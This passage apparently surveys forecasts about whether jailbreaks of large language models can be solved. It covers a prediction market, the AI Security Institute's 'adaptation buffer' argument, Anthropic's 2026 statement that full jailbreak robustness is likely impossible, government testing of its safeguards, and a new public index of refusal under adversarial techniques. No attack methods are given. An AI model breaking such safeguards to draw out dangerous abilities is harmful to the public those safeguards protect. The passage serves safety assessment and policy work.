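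An older market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, had a deadline of the end of 2024. "Solved" meant roughly that a company could offer a model with dangerous abilities to the public and be reasonably certain that users could not draw them out. Judging by the institute's tests, no company had met that standard in practice by then, although the question allowed for a solution that experts endorsed before anyone had deployed it.

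Official assessments are more cautious about dates. The AI Security Institute says its trends report should not be read as a forecast. It does expect safeguards to be useful even if they can be broken, because strong defences on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. On that view, a classifier that experts can break in a few days may still be worth having, as long as most would-be attackers can't copy their methods.

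Anthropic's expectations are close to the forecasts above. In June 2026 it wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks for its models and some narrow harmful ones. It said it aims, with its partners, to find the major ones first. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is compatible with a 90% chance that experts will break the safeguards, since the institute's testers have broken other systems whose safeguards they considered much improved.

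Some new public measures will be easier to follow than occasional expert reports, but they are narrower. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public tests with a new test of whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Because the techniques are common, a rising score would be evidence that developers are fixing known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has published yet.
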